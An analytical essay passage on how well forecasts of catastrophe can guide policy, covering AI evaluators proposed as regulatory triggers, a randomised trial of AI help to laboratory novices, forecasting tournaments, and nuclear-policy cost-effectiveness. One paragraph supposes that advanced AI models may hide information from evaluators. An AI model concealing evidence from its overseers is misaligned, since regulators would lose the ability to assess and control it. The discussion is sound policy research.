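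He accepts that nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast catastrophes, and proposes testing the evaluators on more frequent events. They would first predict things such as the release dates of new models, their scores on future tests and changes in companies' valuations. They would then predict events more closely related to catastrophe, including security failures in biology and success at persuading people to do something costly. For self-improvement, he cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Evaluators could try to predict the speed-ups later models would achieve on larger networks. In each case, regulators would check whether evaluators with inside information did better than superforecasters or prediction markets.

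In his own analysis of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting accuracy, Abaluck finds that the best AI models of 2025 and 2026 are more accurate than those of 2024. They seem to be about as good as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. The comparison with people is indirect because the human forecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Abaluck linked that round to the later ones through two models that were both tested in six rounds in between. Until AI matches superforecasters, he would supplement the evaluators with less frequent forecasts from them.

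Passing these tests would be necessary but not sufficient. An evaluator with access to a company's plans should be good at predicting its release dates, but that is little evidence of whether its 3% forecast of a biological disaster should be 0.3%. The forecasts also assume that the company carries on as planned, so one high enough to stop a model can never be checked. Regulators could score only the forecasts that fell below the threshold, and might never detect an evaluator that raised false alarms.

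Abaluck also leaves the choice of threshold for separate analysis. He considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable and notes that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. A threshold of 10% within a year would allow a steady risk of 2% a year to continue indefinitely, although this adds up to about 18% over a decade. He suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks. Two unrelated dangers of 4% each would then fall below a 5% threshold, although the chance of at least one of them is almost 8%.

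Companies, and perhaps their AI models, would have reasons to mislead the evaluators. Abaluck proposes audits, and penalties up to criminal charges for companies that hide information. He would also keep companies from knowing which evaluators regulators were using, and draw the evaluators from different developers to make collusion harder. However, few developers can build good enough models, so the choice would be limited. He concedes that it is probably impossible to completely prevent advanced models from hiding information, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts. An evaluator that suspected concealment would then have to raise its risk estimate without seeing the hidden evidence, and a company could easily dispute the increase.

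Secrecy would also make the forecasts hard to challenge. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on isolated computers and release only their probabilities, with sealed explanations for regulators. A company ordered to stop work would want to challenge the reasoning, and so might its competitors or the public if the regulator let it continue. A court or legislature would need some way to examine the explanation without exposing the company's code.

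Even an accurate trigger would show only when to act, not which policy to choose. Suppose the evaluators put the risk of a biological disaster over the next year at 6% if a company releases its next model as planned. A pause might lower that to 1%, or only to 5% if attackers could use a rival's model instead. Checking users' identities might reduce the risk nearly as much as a pause, at far less cost.

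## How well such forecasts have done when they could be checked

A country either adopts a policy or does not, so nobody can observe its risk of catastrophe both with and without the policy. Either way, the most likely result is no catastrophe, which fits a forecast of 1% almost as well as a forecast of 0.1%. Nobody has therefore fully tested a forecast of catastrophe under a policy. The closest tests involve smaller outcomes, such as success in a laboratory, which researchers can observe both with and without an intervention.

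### A laboratory trial of help from AI

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models of the time, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was success at all three. Because the groups were assigned at random, the researchers could observe results with and without AI and attribute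 any real difference to AI.

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results before anyone knew them. The last column shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
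| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians of the other 30 forecasters, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecasts for people with AI were much too high. At a 27% chance of success each, about 21 people should have succeeded, but only four did. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, about 12 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than 1%.

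The trial provides much less evidence about the ratio. With five successes in one group and four in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly the effect the superforecasters predicted.

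Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI did better on four of the trial's five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice. The trial does not rule out a doubling, though that is probably too high.

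Forecasters had reason to expect more because models had scored well on tests. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But models frequently gave the beginners incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result falls well short of Righetti's scenario, in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus.

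Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least, but Parry and colleagues warn against concluding much from such small groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups ranked in the same order a little more than 75% of the time.

### What forecasters said they would believe

The same survey asked for the chance that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Forecasters also imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and gave the risk for several possible results. The medians were:

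| Imagined success rate with AI | Risk of the outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the real results and answered again. Their median forecast of the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

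Parry and colleagues do not report whether each person revised their forecast as much as their conditional answers implied, but the medians allow a rough check. Forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed, and about 5% did. In the table, lowering the success rate from 25% to 5% reduces the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, a fall of 57%. Forecasts actually fell by about a third, so forecasters seem to have revised them in the right direction but not far enough.

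That conclusion is weakly supported. Because the figures are rounded, a reported fall from 0.3% to 0.2% could be a relative drop of anywhere from almost nothing to 57%. The imagined trial also used newer models than the real one. A poor result for models from 2026 would be more reassuring about 2028 than a poor result for models from 2025, so a consistent forecaster could react less to the real trial than to the imagined one.

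The overall forecasts were also lower than the conditional ones imply. Before the results, people expected a success rate of 27%, which implies a risk of about 0.7%, but their median forecast was 0.3%. Afterwards, they expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, which implies a risk slightly above 0.3% according to the table, but their median forecast was 0.2%. Group medians can conflict in this way even if each person's forecasts are consistent. People may also give higher numbers when a question makes them picture a specific danger.

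The forecasters agreed much more in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Repeating the trial would show which row of the table applies. The co-author writing for METR recommends trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The median forecast of success with AI in a 2030 repeat is 11%.

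### A capability that arrived without the alarm

Parry and colleagues do not compare their 0.3% with the 1.5% that experts gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk. The two surveys differ in several ways, so the comparison is informal, but it is relevant to how much to trust a conditional forecast.

| | 2025 study | Survey about the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whose median | 46 experts | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists together |
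| Outcome in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage |
| State of AI | Supposed to match a top team of virologists on a test | Had already matched one on that test |
| Median risk | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The difference in outcomes cannot explain the gap, because the later definition is broader and should make the risk higher. The mix of people probably explains little of it either, since superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the 2025 study.

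If the experts' 1.5% had accurately predicted what informed people would believe once AI passed the test, the later median should have been several times higher than 0.3%. The later forecasters may have known more about how poorly the test predicts practical skill, or they may have disagreed with the earlier experts from the start. But overall forecasts in the trial survey were also lower than the conditional ones implied, and both results are consistent with people overstating how much an imagined event would change their minds.

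### The tournament's short-range questions

The 2022 tournament provides a longer record, though its questions had no policy conditions. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in 2025. The table shows the average probabilities the two groups gave to AI achievements that later occurred.

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
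| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. This helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall even though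 they differed so much on AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. They would be useless for judging a new policy, because such a policy is meant to change the trend.

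Forecasters had also underestimated AI in earlier contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which progress on the MATH problems far exceeded what AI experts and superforecasters thought likely, and the superforecasters did worst. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with institute staff, some forecasters defend the record by pointing out that AI's abilities tend to improve together. That would make the four misses in the table closer to one large error than to four independent ones. This is a reasonable point about a single tournament, but it is less persuasive when the same error keeps recurring. Most participants in the 2025 biological study, for example, did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

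Underestimating AI progress distorts a baseline risk more than a conditional forecast. Suppose an expert thinks an AI capability has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% if the capability arrives by then and 1% if it does not. Her baseline risk is 1.4%. If the chance of arrival should have been 50%, the baseline should have been 3%, but her two conditional forecasts may still be right, and a reader can keep them and replace only the 10%.

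Readers cannot use the scores to decide whose view of extinction to trust, because the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

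### Predicting what an intervention will do

Social scientists have more experience comparing predicted effects with measured ones. Hong and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), who found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, as the forecasters did in the laboratory trial.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 kinds of motivation would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was fairly close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 kinds of motivation.

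Forecasts did less well in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2021), which tested 54 programmes for getting about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Forty-five percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, but outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

The two studies are compatible if ranking is easy when treatments differ greatly and hard when they are similar. A panel might then be able to rank a strict DNA screening law against a voluntary code, but not two screening laws with slightly different rules for checking customers. Both experiments also measured everyday behaviour, so forecasters had relevant experience, whereas nobody has comparable experience of attempts to start an epidemic.

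### AI systems as forecasters

AI could make such studies much cheaper. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

The best AI systems have recently caught up with skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and expected AI to overtake them by mid-2027. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus tournament, the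 first that an AI had won.

How much this proves is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench still compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. The Metaculus tournament covered only four months and may not have included the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

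A more specific criticism concerns ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, which come with the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and that no entrant, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. Questions about epidemics under a proposed law seldom have a market price.

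Evidence about conditional questions is scarce and second-hand. Astral Codex Ten says that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. Newer systems are probably better, but the specialists the blog consulted still thought them worse than top superforecasters and were preparing a proper test.

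AI may eventually help separate a policy's effect from what its adoption reveals about the world. That can require a forecast for every combination of the factors that affect both adoption and risk. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. At least one company already attempts something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

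The institute tests such forecasts with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. A researcher can save a game and play on from that point many times, both with and without a change to one decision, and so learn the decision's true causal effect. An AI that confused the two readings of a condition would give measurably wrong answers. Failure would be a good reason not to ask an AI about arms treaties, though doing well in a game with fixed rules would not show that it understands them.

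Like human forecasters, AI systems are weak at forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which the blog counts among their failures. The institute's staff told the blog that instructing a system to assume rapid AI progress does not help much, because the system raises its numbers for everything related to AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. Regulators who used such systems to trigger a pause in AI development would be relying on them in the field where forecasts have been wrong most consistently.

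### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard forecasts of extinction by AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for AI, because nothing similar has happened and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop.

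The forecaster can then appeal only to her track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is irrelevant. We would not believe a good election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year. They add that a government must be able to give reasons for restricting people's freedom, and that a number nobody can explain does not count as one.

They also argue that a forecaster's record cannot show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never answers below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the one without this limit is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the quadratic score.

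These numbers are so large because the test is inefficient. Most of the events are not rare, and because the forecasters answer different questions, luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of the higher score under either rule. A large tournament could ask that many, and could identify someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is near zero, although checking estimates of 1 in a million would still take millions of questions. The objection about relevance would remain, because accuracy about a thousand rare accidents is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

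Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster loses heavily if she calls something nearly impossible and it happens, so she may prefer to give a higher probability. In later tournaments, participants paid to match one another's forecasts may start from the published medians.

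Defenders of these forecasts reply that everybody who discusses the danger is making a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor make one when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A word such as "negligible" can mean 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in a billion to another, and a number at least makes the disagreement visible. Defenders also value changes in a forecast. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting that Russia would not invade.

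That example shows that forecasts about events a few weeks away can be valuable, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute this. For extinction, the defenders put more weight on finding the events that should change people's minds. One of their illustrations shows how hard that is. In it, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 after a huge cyberattack, which she gives a 1% chance. Since 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, her overall estimate should already be at least ten times what she gave.

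The results above support parts of both positions. The tournament confirms that accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. It does not support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer superforecasters to AI experts, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on the AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, which were among the least accurate in the tournament.

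Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The first error would make their estimates of risk too low and the second would make them too high, and nobody knows which error matters more.

A reader of the essay points out that AI risk has no natural baseline against which to measure a policy. We can define the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but AI companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business. Conditional forecasts partly avoid this problem if the question describes both the policy and what would happen without it, but we still lack past cases to check them against.

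### Trusting the ratio but not the level

A forecaster could be badly wrong about the size of a danger and still be right about the proportion by which a policy would reduce it. Suppose she overestimates the number of would-be bioterrorists tenfold. If all the risk comes from them and a screening law would stop half, the relative risk is 0.5 with either her number or the true one, because her error multiplies the risk by the same factor with and without the law.

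An error in a forecast doesn't cancel if it affects only part of the risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% from attackers and 0.1% from laboratory accidents, which the law would not prevent. If the law halves the risk from attackers, the total falls from 1.1% to 0.6%, a cut of 45%. If the true risk from attackers is only 0.1%, the total falls from 0.2% to 0.15%, a cut of 25%.

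The laboratory trial gives some support for treating the level and the ratio as separate problems. The virologists' forecasts of success were 4.5 times too high without AI and nearly eight times too high with it, but the ratio of their two medians, 1.3, matches the pooled estimate from the trial. Some of that match must be luck, since the trial measured the ratio imprecisely and only 17 virologists took part. The superforecasters were much closer on the levels, but their ratio of 2.0 was further off. DellaVigna and Pope's non-experts gave worse estimates of effort than the experts but an equally good ranking. The COVID-19 forecasters of 2020 also ranked some policies much as later research did, despite predicting far too few deaths.

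Forecasters tend to exaggerate the effects of treatments tested in experiments, and an error of this kind does not cancel out when forecasts with and without a policy are compared. The median expert in the 2025 biological study thought that safeguards would cut the risk by 68%. The experiments give reason to expect a smaller cut, but they are too unlike a law on DNA screening to show how much smaller.

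For some policies, researchers could measure part of the ratio directly. If inspectors' test orders showed that a screening law had cut by 60% the share of dangerous DNA orders that suppliers fill, that would be evidence about attackers who depend on buying DNA, and it wouldn't require an estimate of how many such attackers exist. There is no comparable test for a pause in AI development, so a forecast that a pause would halve the risk of extinction rests on the same untested judgements as the forecast of extinction itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to both.

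## From forecasts to priorities among interventions

A foundation that wants to reduce a risk cannot pass a law or sign a treaty. It can pay for research, drafting and lobbying that make adoption more likely. The benefit of its grant depends on three quantities:

Risk reduction bought = baseline risk × relative reduction × rise in the chance of adoption

The relative reduction is 1 minus the relative risk. Suppose the baseline risk is 4%, a policy would halve it, and a grant would raise the policy's chance of adoption from 10% to 15%. The grant would reduce expected risk by 4% × 50% × 5%, or 0.1 percentage points. For a policy that cut the risk by 10%, the same money would achieve the same reduction if it raised the chance of adoption by 25 percentage points.

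Surveys seldom collect all three. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes one in which 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, first on current trends and then with reasonable, cost-effective mitigations. On current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With mitigations, five were still above 10%. These counts don't help a funder decide which mitigations to pay for, because they combine the effects of all of them. They also don't show how much each risk fell, since one that dropped below 10% may have started at 50% or at 11%.

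### The nuclear study

Williams and colleagues did ask for all three in their 2024 study of nuclear war. They interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy and used the interviews to help write two surveys. That spring, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first survey, and all but three of them completed the second in the summer. The experts had at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys.

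The catastrophe was the death of more than 10 million people from nuclear weapons within a five-year period, before 2045. The median expert gave this a 5% chance, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median respondent in a sample of the American public 10%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. People with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and weaker arms-control agreements. Those with low estimates replied that deterrence has held since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities.

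The second survey covered six general policies:

- A crisis communications network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure link for talking in pairs or as a group.
- In failsafe reviews, each of these states would search its own systems for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent them.
- The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess AI used in nuclear command systems, and suspend high-risk uses.
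- All nuclear-armed states would ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.
- The five permanent members, India and Pakistan would sign a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear weapons.
- The United States would end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

Participants estimated how much each policy would change the risk if work on it began immediately, counting only its causal effects. They then estimated the chance that governments would decide to adopt it within three years, first as things stood and then if a non-profit team received $500 million to bring it about. The medians were:

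| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption without and with $500 million | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption without and with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 15% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15%, 30% | 10% | 7%, 10% |
| AI agreement | 20% | 20%, 30% | 7% | 9%, 12% |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 10%, 20% | 3% | 4%, 5% |
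| Test-ban treaty | 10% | 6.5%, 10% | 5% | 5%, 7% |
| Weapons-material treaty | 9% | 5%, 6.5% | 3% | 5%, 9% |

Williams and colleagues do not multiply these figures together, but the formula applies to them. On the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the network would reduce the risk by 5% × 25% × 10%, or 0.125 percentage points, and spending the same amount on failsafe reviews would reduce it by 5% × 20% × 15%, or 0.15 points. The superforecasters' figures reverse the ranking, with a reduction of 1% × 15% × 8%, or 0.012 points, for the network and 1% × 10% × 3%, or 0.003 points, for the reviews. The experts' value is about ten times the superforecasters' for the network and 50 times for the reviews.

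If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, reducing its probability by 0.125 percentage points saves 12,500 lives in expectation, at a cost of $40,000 per life. The next table repeats this calculation for every policy. Its figures are all calculated from the medians above and are not results of the study.

| Policy | Experts: points bought | Experts: cost per life | Superforecasters: points bought | Superforecasters: cost per life |
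|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failsafe reviews | 0.15 | $33,000 | 0.003 | $1.7 million |
| Communications network | 0.125 | $40,000 | 0.012 | $420,000 |
| AI agreement | 0.1 | $50,000 | 0.0021 | $2.4 million |
| End of sole authority | 0.05 | $100,000 | 0.0003 | $17 million |
| Test-ban treaty | 0.0175 | $290,000 | 0.001 | $5 million |
| Weapons-material treaty | 0.007 | $740,000 | 0.0012 | $4.2 million |

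### Why the reversal may not be real

Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people. Williams and colleagues also report the median absolute risk reduction, which they calculated for each participant before taking the median. For the experts, this is 0.85 points for the network and 0.5 for the reviews, compared with 1.25 and 1 from multiplying the medians. Multiplying the smaller figures by the rises in the chance of adoption gives a reduction of 0.085 points for the network and 0.075 for the reviews, so the network ranks first.

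Participants also estimated the factor by which the money would raise the chance of adoption. The experts' median was 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for the reviews, so a 15% chance would rise by 6 and 7.5 percentage points respectively. Combining these rises with the original baseline and relative reductions gives exactly the same result for both, 0.075 points. The superforecasters' figures favour the network by all three methods.

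Calculating the whole product for each participant before summarising would be better. A funder who wants to know the expected number of lives saved needs the average. A few participants' estimates could dominate that average, because the middle half of the experts' estimates of the network's absolute risk reduction ran from 0.02 to 4.4 points.

The participants' own rankings are a partial substitute. They ranked nine policies, these six and three for a particular rivalry, by how much they would like to see each adopted and by how much they would like the $500 million to go to it. For funding, they were to consider the policy's effects, its chance of adoption and the difference the money would make. These are the average ranks, where 1 is the best possible:

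| Policy | Experts: adoption | Experts: funding | Superforecasters: adoption | Superforecasters: funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications network | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Failsafe reviews | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| AI agreement | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Test-ban treaty | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Weapons-material treaty | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| End of sole authority | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

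Experts and superforecasters would both fund the network first and the reviews second. The reversal in the products therefore probably comes from multiplying medians rather than from a real disagreement between the two groups.

The experts preferred that governments adopt the test-ban treaty rather than the AI agreement, but they would rather fund the AI agreement. This is because they expected the money to raise the AI agreement's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points and the treaty's by only 3.5.

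The sole-authority policy's low ranking is harder to explain. By the experts' median forecasts, it would reduce the risk nearly three times as much as the test-ban treaty, yet both groups ranked it last for funding. One reason may be that some respondents thought it would increase the risk, which the median reduction of 10% doesn't show. These respondents, 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters, thought it would slow the American response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

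### Costs, side effects and the size of the catastrophe

A fuller calculation includes the policy's other effects and what it costs to run:

Net benefit = rise in the chance of adoption × (absolute risk reduction × harm + other benefits − other costs) − grant

The funder spends the grant whether or not governments adopt the policy, but the policy's costs and side effects arise only if they do. Suppose running the network would cost governments $2 billion by 2045. Because the grant raises the probability of adoption by 10 percentage points, it adds $200 million to their expected spending, and the total cost per life rises from $40,000 to $56,000.

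The size of the harm matters more than such costs. The study counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10 million people, but a large nuclear war could kill far more. If nine in ten catastrophes killed 10 million people and the tenth killed a billion, the average would be 109 million. The network's cost per life would then fall to about $3,700, if it prevented the largest wars as often as the smaller ones. It might prevent the largest wars more often, because leaders could use it to negotiate after the first strikes. A review that prevents false alarms does little once a war has begun, so accounting for the largest wars could change which policy ranks first.

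Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness for this reason. Much of any policy's benefit probably comes from reducing the risk of unlikely but enormous wars, and the survey used only one threshold. The dollar figures above illustrate the method and are too uncertain to set a budget.

Using a single budget of $500 million is another limitation. Suppose the first $20 million would pay for enough staff and meetings to raise the chance of failsafe reviews by five of the experts' 15 percentage points. That would save 5,000 lives in expectation at $4,000 each, and the remaining $480 million would save 10,000 at $48,000 each. A foundation might then want to make only the $20 million grant. To learn whether returns fall this way, organisers would have to ask forecasters for the chance of adoption at several budgets.

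A government needs a different version of the calculation because it controls some policies directly. The United States could end the president's sole authority by itself, which would reduce the risk by 5% × 10%, or half a percentage point, on the experts' medians. The communications network would reduce it by 1.25 points, but only if every nuclear-armed state joined. A president and a foundation could therefore use the same forecasts and correctly choose different priorities.

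### Policies that prevent the same wars

A funder who supports several policies cannot add up their effects. The experts' separate estimates for the six policies add up to a 94% cut in risk. If the policies worked independently, each would cut its percentage from the risk that the others left. The network and the reviews together would then cut the risk by 40%, because 0.75 × 0.8 leaves 60% of it, and all six would cut it by 65%. The experts' median estimate for all six was 50%, which suggests that they expected some overlap.

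The other medians complicate this conclusion. If the superforecasters' six median cuts were independent, they would combine to 36%, but the median superforecaster expected 42% for the whole bundle. Some policies may reinforce one another, for example if trust built through one agreement makes another work better, or the gap may be another effect of combining medians. In absolute terms, the experts' six median reductions add up to 2.01 percentage points, and their median for the whole bundle was 2 points, which shows no overlap. Asking participants directly about pairs of policies would be more informative.

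The network and the reviews plausibly overlap because both could stop a war that starts with a false alarm. Suppose that, out of 100 possible catastrophes, the network would prevent 25 and the reviews 20, with 15 prevented by either one. The two policies together would prevent 30, so adding the reviews to an existing network would prevent only five more.

The overlap matters less before anyone has built the network. The experts gave the network only a 25% chance of being built, even with funding. If reviews go ahead, they would prevent 20 catastrophes in the 75% of cases without a network and five in the 25% with one, for an average of 16.25. The overlap therefore reduces the reviews' value by about a fifth. This assumes that the chances of adopting the two policies are independent. But better relations between the nuclear powers would make both more likely, so the overlap would reduce the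 reviews' value by more than this.

Categories of risk can overlap in the same way. According to GlobeNewswire, the researchers who ran the survey of 24 AI risks warned against combining the separate probabilities into one figure. A single cyberattack on a power grid might count under AI-enabled weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. A funder who added up a safeguard's benefits across all three categories would count the same lives three times.

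### Policies for one rivalry

The survey also covered 17 policies specific to Russia and NATO, China and the United States, India and Pakistan, or the Korean Peninsula. Few people judged each one, and Williams and colleagues advise particular caution when comparing policies for different rivalries. Participants mostly ranked them below the general policies, with an average rank for funding of 6.2 against 4.4.

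There were two notable exceptions. The 25 experts who considered a successor to the New START treaty gave it an average rank of 3.5 for adoption. They expected $500 million to raise its chance of adoption only from 20% to 25%. If the baseline risk is 5% and the treaty would cut it by 20%, as they expected, the money would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a third as much as if it were spent on failsafe reviews. Ten experts considered regular, high-level nuclear talks between China and the United States. They expected the talks to cut the risk by 25% and the funding to raise the chance of adoption from 45% to 55%. Funding the talks would therefore lower the risk by 0.125 points, the same as funding the communications network.

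These effects look too large given the results of the first survey. Experts who chose to answer questions about China and the United States gave a median 15% chance that this rivalry would be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened. Talks that removed all of that danger would cut total risk by 15%, or by more if they also calmed other conflicts. For Russia and NATO the figure was 25%, so a treaty that affected only those countries would have to prevent four-fifths of the catastrophes between them to cut total risk by 20%.

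Some participants may have estimated how much the talks would reduce the risk from the rivalry, instead of the total risk. In that case, the talks would cut the total risk by 25% of 15%, or 3.75%, and the money would buy a reduction of about 0.02 points instead of 0.125. But the groups were small and some of their members changed between surveys, so we can't tell from the medians how many people made this mistake.

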